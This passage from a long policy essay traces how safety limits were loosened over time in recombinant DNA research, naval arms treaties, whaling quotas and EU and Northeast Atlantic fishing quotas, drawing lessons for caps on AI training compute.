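The difference also makes a clean record less useful. Most shuttle flights resembled earlier ones, so their success was some evidence about the next. The exception was Challenger's last launch, which took place at a temperature 22 degrees below that of any previous launch. In that respect, it was more like a step up in training compute than earlier flights were. Thiokol's engineers wanted to stay within the temperature range of past launches, which was sensible because the shuttle could wait for warmer weather. A gatekeeper for AI cannot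 adopt the same rule without ending the escalation, because every step to a larger model deliberately goes beyond past experience.

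## Recombinant DNA research: a halt relaxed in stages, 1974–1983

Biologists in the 1970s loosened their restrictions on recombinant DNA research on purpose and largely in public, whereas NASA's managers loosened their standard for the O-rings without planning to. The biologists halted some experiments in 1974, agreed a year later to resume most of them under graded safety rules, and expected to revise the rules as they learned more. By the early 1980s, most of the work was exempt from the rules. No harm from it had come to light, but historians still disagree about whether evidence or pressure did more to loosen the rules.

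In a recombinant DNA experiment, a researcher joins DNA from one organism to a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and puts the loop into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Other strains of this bacterium live in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread.

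### The halt and its two exits

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, because the virus caused tumours in hamsters. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

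Berg's group admitted that it had little data and was acting on a possible danger. It asked scientists to wait until someone had better evaluated the hazards or there were adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Only the first condition required evidence about how dangerous the experiments were. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as universally observed.

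About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director a few months later and ran the agency through most of the events that followed, reconstructs the debate from the records in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In his account, James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the halt, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

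The evidence about danger had changed little, although two British researchers presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked members of the plasmid panel which of them had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little.

The prospects for containment had changed more. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. One group drafted a design for a safer carrier of foreign DNA overnight. The participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and only four or five opposed the final statement.

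Most of the people making the decision wanted to do the experiments, and Berg had chosen the guest list himself. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking the participants to continue the halt until the public had a say, but they never formally discussed it. A dissenter from inside the field had more success. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wrote a minority report on his own, insisting that experiments with animal viruses wait for safer carriers. A day later, his panel unanimously endorsed biological as well as physical containment.

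The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk, with matching precautions. It called for the strongest protection at the beginning and for revisions "upward or downward" with experience. Some experiments stayed on hold, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The halt otherwise ended because scientists had agreed on ways to contain the danger, although they had not shown that it was small and some of the containment measures had yet to be built.

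### The rules of 1976

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. It then spent most of 1975 drafting its own. NIH issued the final guidelines, the first revision after the halt, in June 1976. They were stricter than the interim rules, according to the abstract of the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

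Bernard Talbot, a senior NIH official, explains the guidelines' two scales in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). P1 to P4 described the laboratory, and EK1 to EK3 described how well the bacteria could survive outside it.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The practices of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
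| P3 | A laboratory that constantly draws air inwards |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |
| EK1 | K-12 with approved plasmids or bacterial viruses |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that it is very unlikely to survive outside, for example because it needs rare nutrients and is sensitive to sunlight and bile |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals had confirmed |

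The guidelines gave each kind of experiment a minimum on both scales. The Asilomar statement had already allowed one kind of protection to make up for another. For example, researchers could work with certain purified pieces of virus DNA under its moderate-risk precautions, then move to low-risk precautions once safer hosts existed. Researchers could therefore qualify for looser rules by improving containment, without anyone deciding that the experiments were less dangerous than first thought.

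The guidelines bound only research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to follow them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have gone further, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

NIH expected to revise the guidelines often but wrote no procedure for doing so. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, former NIH director Donald Fredrickson recalls that the guidelines needed revision within six months and then stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. He regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote them did not consult more experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

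### Falmouth and the polyoma mice

The committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977. In June a group of experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12. Talbot reports that they agreed the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. They reasoned that a bacterium needs many traits at once to cause an epidemic, and that K-12, after about fifty years in laboratories, survives poorly in the gut.

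The participants at Falmouth addressed a narrower question than Berg's group had raised. In its original letter, the group worried that *E. coli* would pass foreign DNA to other bacteria, which could happen even if K-12 itself soon died. Some participants complained afterwards that the summary sent to NIH understated this possibility. The consensus also did not cover experiments in other hosts.

In 1977, biologists doing basic research made another reassuring discovery. Extra stretches of DNA, now called introns, interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove them, so a bacterium that picks up a random piece of animal DNA will usually fail to make the animal's protein. Biologists learned this partly from recombinant DNA experiments, which supports the case for going ahead in steps. But the discovery was reassuring mainly about accidents. Companies soon got bacteria to make human insulin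 by giving them genes without introns, and someone could do the same with a gene for something harmful.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two virologists at NIH, set out to test whether a virus cloned in bacteria could infect an animal, which neither Falmouth nor the discovery of introns had tested. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Polyoma suited the test because a tiny dose of the virus infects a mouse and leaves detectable antibodies. Opponents sued to stop the experiment, and Fredrickson records that NIH won the case only in March 1978.

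The results came out in early 1979. Mice fed or injected with the live bacteria did not become infected. The researchers also put polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. This carrier was harmless to the mice when it held a single copy, but injecting it could cause infection when it held two copies joined end to end, although far less readily than polyoma itself.

Supporters of looser rules compared these results with the natural virus and concluded that cloning made it much safer. Critics replied that *E. coli* does not normally carry a mouse virus, so even a rare infection by this route was a new hazard. The first comparison suits a researcher choosing how to study polyoma, but the critics' comparison is better for judging the added risk from an escape. By either comparison, the result for live bacteria was reassuring. But the experiment used only one virus, in mice, with laboratory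 strains, so it could not show what would happen if the DNA moved into hardier gut bacteria or if the inserted gene made a toxin or a hormone.

### Each relaxation and what came before it

The main revisions appear below, each with the evidence that had become available since the previous one. The dates and changes come mostly from *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress.

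| Date | What NIH relaxed | New evidence since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments and exemptions for the least risky; the outright ban on the most dangerous ones ended | Falmouth, introns, and expert meetings on viruses and plant diseases |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with K-12; many researchers no longer had to give NIH details of their experiments and notified only a local committee | The polyoma results |
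| November 1980 | Lower containment for work in other hosts, and further changes to notification | An NIH workshop on risk in April, and more experience |
| July 1981 | An exemption for work with K-12 and a few other hosts | Mainly a longer record without known harm |
| April 1982 | A simplified set of rules, with advance review kept for certain experiments | Mainly a longer record without known harm |

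After the ban ended in 1978, several of those experiments still needed approval from the committee and NIH's director, according to a text published by the National Academies.

About 80% of studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption left roughly a fifth of the work under the guidelines. The National Academies later put the exempt share at nearly 90%. Only some of the remaining experiments needed advance approval from a local committee or NIH, so by then at most a little over a tenth of experiments faced prior review.

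The first revision of the NIH guidelines took 30 months. NIH then changed them about every three months until August 1982, and nearly all the differences Talbot lists between the 1978 and 1982 versions reduced control. These changes resemble the pattern that worries critics of staged escalation, but they came faster partly because the 1978 revision had added a procedure for making them. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public, and an official decided.

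### Two readings

Many biologists regard the relaxation as learning. They had imagined dangers they could not measure, adopted strict rules as a precaution, and loosened them when the dangers did not appear. One of them, Alexander Rich, told the National Academies that scientists had done between 100,000 and a million experiments without causing even "a sniffle". On this view, the mistake was too much caution. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, notes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by early 1979 even Singer complained that the rules were loosening too slowly.

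Historians such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky put more weight on pressure. American biologists did not want to fall behind foreign laboratories with looser rules. Investors had become interested in biotechnology, and Wright's history, *Molecular Politics*, dates a "cloning gold rush" to 1979–1982, when NIH made most of its changes. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. The committee that recommended each change was also part of NIH, which funded the research, and the committee's first 14 members were all scientists. Wright does not accept that the scientific facts dictated the policy, because she thinks much remained uncertain.

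The order of events partly supports each side. The committee started drafting looser rules five months before the Falmouth meeting, so it wanted to relax them before the meeting took place. But NIH did not adopt the revision until 18 months after Falmouth, and it held two public hearings and further expert meetings in between. For ordinary work with E. coli K-12, the evidence clearly came before the decision.

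The evidence was thinner for viruses. NIH lowered containment for most experiments in December 1978, before Rowe and Martin had published the most direct test of the danger, and did not propose its first general programme for assessing the risks until April 1979. Opponents of the research bear some responsibility for the delay in the Rowe and Martin test, since they had gone to court to block it even though it might have supported their case.

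The polyoma results did precede the January 1980 revision, but Rowe also sat on NIH's committee, and in 1979 he and Allan Campbell proposed exempting most work with K-12. Rowe was well placed to judge the risk because he had measured part of it, but he was also helping to decide how much his own experiment proved. NIH at first granted less than the two men wanted, and K-12 did not become exempt until July 1981.

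That exemption is the hardest of the changes to attribute to new evidence. Johnson reports that it followed a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees, which had to administer the rules at each institution. Easing the committees' workload was a reasonable aim, but their workload was not evidence of how dangerous the research was. NIH had already had its best evidence about K-12 for at least two years. The exemption may have been right, but if so, NIH should have made it sooner.

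Commercial pressure explains less of the relaxation than its timing suggests. Companies did meet NIH officials during the 1978 revision, and several wanted to grow bacteria in volumes above 10 litres. Those that chose to follow the guidelines needed the director's approval for this, and the committee recommended approval to produce insulin, growth hormone and other proteins. But NIH could not legally compel companies that took no federal money to follow the guidelines, so these companies had less to gain from looser rules than university scientists did. The largest revision also came before the years that Wright calls a gold rush.

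Competition from abroad is harder to assess. Walters observes that many industrial countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. They may all have been responding to the same findings, or each may have feared falling behind the others. To show that competition played a part, the historians would need to find a country that loosened a rule its own experts still considered necessary.

An all-scientist committee wrote the strict rules of 1976 and a broader one later relaxed them, so the committee's make-up matters less than it might seem. At the end of 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them experts in fields such as law, ethics or public health. Krimsky joined it. The newcomers still depended on biologists for information, just as senior NASA officials depended on project engineers, but they could question the biologists in public.

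A group with no professional stake in the research had reached a similar view. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. Talbot's list of its members includes a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Krimsky was on this board too. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under NIH's guidelines with a few extra restrictions. But it was judging the strict rules of 1976, so its approval does not automatically extend to the exemptions that followed.

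The committee also rejected one large relaxation. In April 1981 Campbell and David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary and removing all penalties. A working group objected, but the committee published a voluntary version for comment. In February 1982, however, it voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. This is good evidence against a pure ratchet, because the proposal had momentum and the support of some of the field's most respected scientists. NIH was also willing to punish violations. When it found that Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, had used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission, it restricted his research grants.

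Overall, the revisions look more like justified relaxation than drift, at least for ordinary work with K-12. The justification is weaker for viruses in 1978, when NIH relied on expert judgement while a relevant experiment was under way.

### What the safety record can settle

By 1983, according to Talbot, researchers in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. The shuttle had flown safely only 24 times before the Challenger accident. If Rich's lower figure of 100,000 experiments is right, and each carried the same independent chance of harm, the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials) gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 33,000 per experiment. With a million experiments, the bound would be about 1 in 333,000.

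Those bounds assume that someone would have noticed the harm. An outbreak of an unusual disease would probably attract attention, but an escaped plasmid that spread antibiotic resistance among gut bacteria might be hard to trace to a laboratory. The bounds also apply only to the average experiment. Most of the work put harmless genes into K-12, often under stricter containment than it needed, and researchers did very few of the experiments that Berg's group had feared most. A million uneventful insertions of fruit-fly DNA are therefore weak evidence about the risk of cloning a toxin gene. If the true risk had been as high as the second bound allows, a million experiments would have caused about three accidents, any of which could have been serious.

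The record therefore supports the exemption for routine cloning, but gives much weaker support for relaxing the rules on dangerous genes. We cannot tell from it whether NIH had good enough grounds in December 1978 or was merely lucky. The best-known death in the field, Jesse Gelsinger's in a 1999 gene therapy trial, is not evidence against relaxing the rules. Gene therapy is given directly to patients, and rules for containing laboratory bacteria were never meant to make it safe.

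Caution seems to have delayed the research only slightly. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set it back by two or three years at most. He blames much of the trouble between 1976 and 1978 on the lack of a procedure for revising the rules, which made any proposal to change them look like an attempt to break them.

The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists cloning in K-12 schools as exempt, except with DNA from organisms in the two highest risk groups. Cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms was also among the experiments that the scientists at Asilomar had decided to put off.

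## Battleships, whales and fish: limits that states renegotiated

NASA and NIH each belonged to a government that could have overruled them, but nobody can overrule the parties to a treaty. If the United States and China capped training compute, they would also decide when to raise the cap, and each would be thinking about what the other might do with a higher one. States have been in this position before, with limits on the size of battleships, the number of whales killed and the weight of fish caught.

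### Battleships and the escalator clause

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning bigger battleships than they could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore over 16 inches. The treaty also capped the total battleship tonnage of each navy, at 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, and paused most new construction for ten years. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to extend the pause to the end of 1936.

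These limits slowed the building of battleships, but some of the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty text, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, allowed smaller warships to carry guns of up to 8 inches and did not limit the number of these ships. The signatories were soon building large cruisers with 8-inch guns. Developers under a cap on training runs would have a similar reason to put more effort into whatever the cap didn't count.

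Japan resented its lower total. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks in London when the other powers refused it equality. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March without Japan or Italy. They stopped limiting the number of battleships and lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, but kept the limit of 35,000 tons per ship, which appears in the official text held by the National Library of New Zealand.

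They also included provisions for raising both limits. If any of the Washington powers had not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937, the gun limit would return to 16 inches. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, describes a broader "escalator clause" that let the signatories depart from the limits if a country outside the treaty started building a ship that exceeded them.

| Date | Largest battleship | Largest gun | Reason for the change |
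|---|---|---|---|
| February 1922 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Original limits |
| March 1936 | 35,000 tons | 14 inches | Britain wanted smaller, cheaper ships |
| April 1937 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Japan had not accepted the 14-inch limit by the deadline |
| June 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches | Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ships |

Governments raised the limit in 1938 because they suspected Japan of building battleships over 35,000 tons. The Navy General Board, another naval history site, explains that they needed solid evidence to accuse Japan, which they didn't have. In February 1938 they asked Japan for an assurance that it was keeping to 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to give one. Three months earlier, Japan had in fact begun building the Yamato, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns, which was far larger than even the new limit allowed.

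Each government had its own reason for wanting larger ships than the limit allowed. A larger ship could carry heavier guns and thicker armour. Japan could not hope to build as many ships as the United States, so it wanted each one to be stronger, and the other powers wanted to keep up. None of these reasons showed that large battleships were less dangerous than people had thought in 1922, and Anthropic's argument about competitors failed the same test. But the test fits battleships less well because they endangered other navies, so a country that obeyed a limit alone would become less safe. If a developer might lose control of its own AI model, training a larger one to match a rival does not make the developer safer.

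The escalator clause also rewarded waiting. Britain planned to start ten new battleships by 1940–41 and designed the first of them, the King George V class, with 14-inch guns to comply with the limit it had asked for. The United States started its next battleships later and switched them to 16-inch guns once the deadline had passed. An AI company that built its systems around a low cap could end up at the same disadvantage if its rivals expected the cap to rise.

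The clause spared the parties some bargaining. They had already agreed on both the trigger and the new limit for guns, so nobody had to negotiate over those in 1937. They still had to negotiate the tonnage in 1938, when Britain, still hoping to save money, said it would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons. Most of the exit clauses in Finke's survey of treaties let a state leave, whereas this one kept three navies inside a looser agreement. But the clause could only loosen the limits. The National Library of New Zealand's text of the closing articles shows that the parties left any tightening to a conference in 1941, where they would discuss smaller ships and guns in light of experience, but most of them were at war by then.

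States could easily misstate even tonnage, which seems simple to check. Germany and Italy both built battleships that displaced more than 40,000 tons but officially listed them at 35,000.

### One quota for all the large whales

The countries that hunted whales in the Antarctic shared an interest in leaving enough of them to breed. Under a convention signed in 1946, they set up the International Whaling Commission, which limited each season's Antarctic catch in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The limit started at 16,000 units and had fallen only to about 15,000 by the late 1950s.

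The unit made the rules simple but hid what was happening to each species. A crew that met a blue whale had a strong reason to kill it, however rare the species had become, because it was the most valuable single catch. The fleet could then fill the rest of the quota with smaller species, so the total could stay almost level while hunters depleted one species after another. Gulland, in *Plight of the Whales*, an article based on a BBC talk in the 1960s, contrasted the nearly 30,000 blue whales killed in a single season thirty years earlier with barely a hundred in the latest one.

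In the 1950s, most of the commission's scientists thought whalers were killing too many fin whales. A Dutch biologist, E. J. Slijper, disputed the evidence for a decline, and his government opposed cuts. Because the data were poor, he could always ask for more data, and meanwhile whaling continued at the existing rate.

A government that lost an argument in the commission could still exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within 90 days. The other members then had extra time to object as well. They had reason to use it, because a country that accepted a cut alone would leave more whales for its rivals. The commission could therefore enforce only the cuts that every whaling country was willing to accept.

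Governments could also leave the convention. After talks on dividing up the Antarctic catch failed in 1959, Norway resigned, followed by the Netherlands. A contemporary summary, *International Whaling Commission*, records that there was no overall international quota for the 1959–60 season, though the commission's figure reportedly stayed at 15,000 units. The commission suspended the limit for the next two seasons while it tried to persuade the countries that had left to rejoin.

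In 1960 the commission also asked three population experts from countries outside Antarctic whaling to assess the stocks. Gulland, who worked at a British fisheries laboratory, joined them later. For the 1964–65 season the scientists recommended 4,000 units, with further cuts to follow. Gulland reports that the four countries still whaling in the Antarctic rejected these cuts. They agreed among themselves on 8,000 units and caught about 7,000.

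By then the fleets often could not find enough whales to reach the official limits. In 1962–63 the limit was 15,000 units and the catch was about 11,300. A year later they were 10,000 and about 8,400. A falling limit can therefore reflect a shrinking catch rather than restraint. An observer from a conservation society wrote in *New Whaling Agreements* that most countries had agreed to an unrealistic figure "to preserve the pretence of adherence" to an international agreement.

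The whaling countries overhunted partly for economic reasons, not only out of ignorance. They had bought factory ships that had few other uses, and any whales one fleet spared could be killed by another. Whales also breed slowly. If a population can grow by 5% a year and money invested elsewhere earns 10%, an owner who cares only about profit makes more by killing the whales quickly and investing the proceeds. Better science would not have changed that calculation, though firm national quotas might have removed the fear that a rival would take the remaining whales.

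The commission's experience in the 1960s is a reason not to rely too heavily on Finke's argument that loosening a treaty is better than having states violate it. Norway and the Netherlands rejoined and the commission survived, but for several years its limits protected very few whales. Humane Society International, which campaigns against whaling, blames this on the commission's lack of political will and legal authority to override high quotas.

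Reform came slowly. The commission cut the limit to 4,500 units for 1965–66 and protected blue whales completely at about the same time. In 1971 it decided to abolish the blue whale unit, although Fitter, in *USA Gets Tough on Whales*, described the next season's quota as again unrealistically high. In 1982 it voted to stop all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. By then many countries without whaling fleets had joined, and most of the votes belonged to governments that gave up nothing by tightening the limit.

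The commission's scientists also designed a formula to replace the bargaining if whaling resumed. It uses only past catch records and population surveys, including the surveys' margins of error. If the estimated population is below 54% of its size before whaling, the limit is zero. Above that level, a larger population allows a larger catch, and greater uncertainty reduces it. Slijper's demand for better data would have backfired under this rule, because weak data would have meant fewer whales for the Dutch fleet. The scientists tested the formula in simulations of a hundred years of whaling, including some with incorrect catch records.

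The commission accepted the formula in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch. Members also wanted a system of inspection and enforcement, called the Revised Management Scheme. An FAO study describes the scheme as still under negotiation, but the talks later broke down, partly because some governments opposed whaling under any rules.

Norway shows that a government can keep a formula and still loosen the limit by changing one number in it. It objected to the 1982 decision, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and calculates its own quotas for minke whales with a version of the commission's formula. The commission's version aims for the population to eventually reach 72% of its size before whaling. Norway lowered this target to 60%, which allows a larger catch. Minke whales are fairly numerous and Norwegian whalers often don't fill their quota, so the change may have done little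 harm.

### What EU ministers do with scientific advice

Fisheries ministers in the European Union set an annual catch limit for each main fish stock. Scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advise on how much boats can catch. For most stocks, each country gets a fixed percentage of the EU's total. A minister who wants more fish for their own country's boats must swap quota with another country or persuade the other ministers to raise the total for everyone.

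Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, compared the limits for 2001 to 2015 with the advice. They collected about 3,000 decisions and could match roughly half of them to advice. For each match, they subtracted the advised tonnage from the agreed tonnage. They then added up the excess and divided it by the total advice, so large stocks counted for more. They counted a limit at or below the advice as zero excess, so caution over one stock could not cancel out excess in another.

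On average, ministers set the limits 20% above the scientists' advice, or about 471,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but about seven in ten limits exceeded the advice throughout.

These figures are partly estimates. Where the scientists' areas did not match the ministers' areas, Carpenter and colleagues divided the advice equally between them. They asked the European Commission how it matched the areas but got no answer. The overall trend is probably large enough to hold despite any errors this introduced.

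A lower quota costs fishing crews money the same year, while the benefit comes later and may go partly to other countries. Carpenter and colleagues quote John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, who said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". Spain and Portugal, whose stocks needed the deepest cuts, exceeded the advised limits by the largest percentage, 37% each. That may have kept the stocks low, so that the next year's advice called for equally deep cuts. Short-term losses are only part of the explanation, because Denmark's limits were 17% above the advice even though the advice would on average have let it increase its quotas slightly.

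Secrecy probably helped. The New Economics Foundation, which also employed two of the study's researchers, points out in its 2017 briefing *Landing the Blame* that ministers negotiate in private and publish only the result. So voters cannot easily see which minister asked for more.

In 2013 the EU changed the law to require ministers to bring fishing down to the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely. The deadline was 2015 where possible and 2020 at the latest. The reform's effect is hard to judge from the study, because the excess was already falling and only two years of the data come after the reform. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) reported a slow start, with 36 stocks under sustainable limits in 2016, the same number as in 2015.

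Later results look better. World Fishing reports that, for 2026, ministers set 81% of the EU's limits in the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark and Sweden in line with the sustainable-yield advice. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven in ten, which also included the Baltic and many stocks shared with other countries. The advice is also easier to follow when stocks are recovering. Carpenter and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ministers in the 1980s and early 1990s followed the advice well only when it called for small changes.

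For 2027, the European Commission proposed large cuts to the Baltic limits for accidental catches: 88% for western cod, 51% for eastern cod and 45% for western herring. 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r* reports that in October 2026 ministers kept the existing limits instead. These limits were small, at 266 tonnes for western cod, and boats that hit one may have to stop fishing for healthier species as well. Ministers also raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71%, when the Commission had proposed 49%. That increase is easier to defend because the new limit was still below the scientists' figure, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*.

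### Mackerel, where nobody can impose a total

EU ministers set one legally binding limit, but for mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic, each government can set its own quota. The fish swim through the waters of the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russian boats catch them in international waters. Carpenter and colleagues found that limits exceeded scientific advice by 24% where countries outside the EU held a large share of the stock, compared with 19% elsewhere. World Fishing reports that mackerel catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

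| Year | ICES advice | Total agreed | Who agreed to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 tonnes | 576,958 tonnes | All six coastal parties |
| 2026 | 174,357 tonnes | 299,010 tonnes | Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes |
| 2027 | 352,938 tonnes | 352,938 tonnes | All six coastal parties |

The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records that the parties agreed to follow the advice for 2025, but they did not agree on how to divide the total among all six. A government could therefore endorse the sustainable total and then claim a share that left too little for the others.

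In September 2025, ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026. The stock had fallen below all of ICES's reference levels. In December, four governments agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes. The Faroese side said this followed ICES's maximum sustainable yield principle, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. The governments seem to have used the fishing rate that ICES recommends for a healthy stock, without the reduction it applies to a depleted one.

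The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) called the deal a measurable reduction in fishing pressure, and the new catch limit was 48% below the previous year's. In an objection published by EU Reporter, the European Commission said that the limit was 72% above what scientists had advised and that nobody had consulted the EU. Both figures are correct, but the scientists had called for a 70% cut, so the comparison with the previous year is little evidence of whether the new limit was safe.

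The four governments gave themselves 79.45% of their total, or about 237,600 tonnes, which was already 36% above the advised catch for all countries combined. Russia then set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*. This brought the combined quotas to 75% above the advice, not counting any catch by the EU or Greenland. The other members of the regional fisheries body responded by capping Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes from late August 2026, and the EU, Britain and Iceland closed their ports to vessels carrying more. Governments can apparently enforce a limit on a country outside their agreement before they agree on a limit for themselves.

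High quotas can also strengthen a government's position in later talks. The EU fishing industry complained that the new mackerel agreement rewarded countries that had set inflated quotas for years (Baird Maritime, *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*). The industry wanted a larger share for its own boats, but its complaint is plausible. If negotiators divide a stock partly by past catches, a country that holds back can end up with a permanently smaller share.

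On 30 September 2026 ICES raised its advised mackerel catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reported a 102% increase, made because the spawning stock was back above the precautionary limit. A day later, *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that ICES had recommended an 11% cut. The 102% increase is relative to the previous advice, and the 11% cut is presumably relative to the expected 2026 catch. If so, boats were on course to catch about 397,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what ICES had advised.

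The six coastal parties accepted the new total in October. Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, a Russian trade report, says they again failed to agree on shares. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports that in November the regional fisheries body adopted the total by majority vote and allotted Russia 1,765 tonnes, with Russia voting against.

This increase is a justified relaxation, since scientists who hold no quota had revised their estimate of the stock. The new advice is also higher than the 299,010 tonnes set for 2026, which makes that figure look less reckless than it did. But the four governments had no such evidence when they set it, so the new advice doesn't make their decision a good one.

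They have shown some interest in a formula. The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) asks ICES to test this rule for years when the spawning stock is below a trigger level:

fishing rate = target rate × (spawning stock / trigger level)

If the stock falls to half the trigger level, the permitted rate also halves. Boats then take half the usual fraction of half as many fish, so the catch falls to roughly a quarter. When the stock is above the trigger, the rate stays at the target, and in some versions the permitted catch may not rise by more than 25% or fall by more than 20% in a year.

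The effect of a cap on yearly increases depends heavily on the starting point. If the mackerel limit could rise by at most 25% in 2027, it could reach about 218,000 tonnes from the advised 174,357. From the 299,010 tonnes that the four governments actually set, it could reach about 374,000, enough to allow the full catch in the new advice. The draft rule measures increases from the previous year's limit, not the previous year's advice, so a government that exceeded the advice one year would start from a higher base the next. The draft suspends the cap when the stock is at or below the trigger.

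The same request asks what would happen if catches were consistently 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice. The answer could be useful, given the record, but it would also show governments how much excess they could defend. In another request, described in ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, Britain, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroes asked in 2026 for rules that would allow some fishing even if the stock was below safe limits. They cited socio-economic considerations as part of the reason.

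Blue whiting already has a long-term rule of this kind. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports that the recommended catch for 2027 rose by 25%, the most the rule permits in one year. The rule limited the increase, so no one had to argue for restraint. But the governments have not agreed on how to share blue whiting either, so their separate quotas can still add up to more than the rule allows.

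### How soon a mistake shows

ICES assesses the main fish stocks every year. If a limit is too high, the next few surveys will usually show fewer fish, and most stocks can recover once boats catch less. The estimates are imprecise, as the swing in mackerel advice from a 70% cut to a 102% increase suggests, but governments get a new one each autumn.

With whales, mistakes took much longer to find. In 1989, more than twenty years after the commission protected Antarctic blue whales, scientists estimated that 453 were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grim Report Notes Severely Depleted Whale Populations* (1989). Other recent estimates had been 6,000 to 11,000, and there may have been 250,000 before whaling. Surveys in the 1990s then raised the figure to about 2,300. Some of the commission's data had also been false, because Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales that they never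 reported. This became known only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

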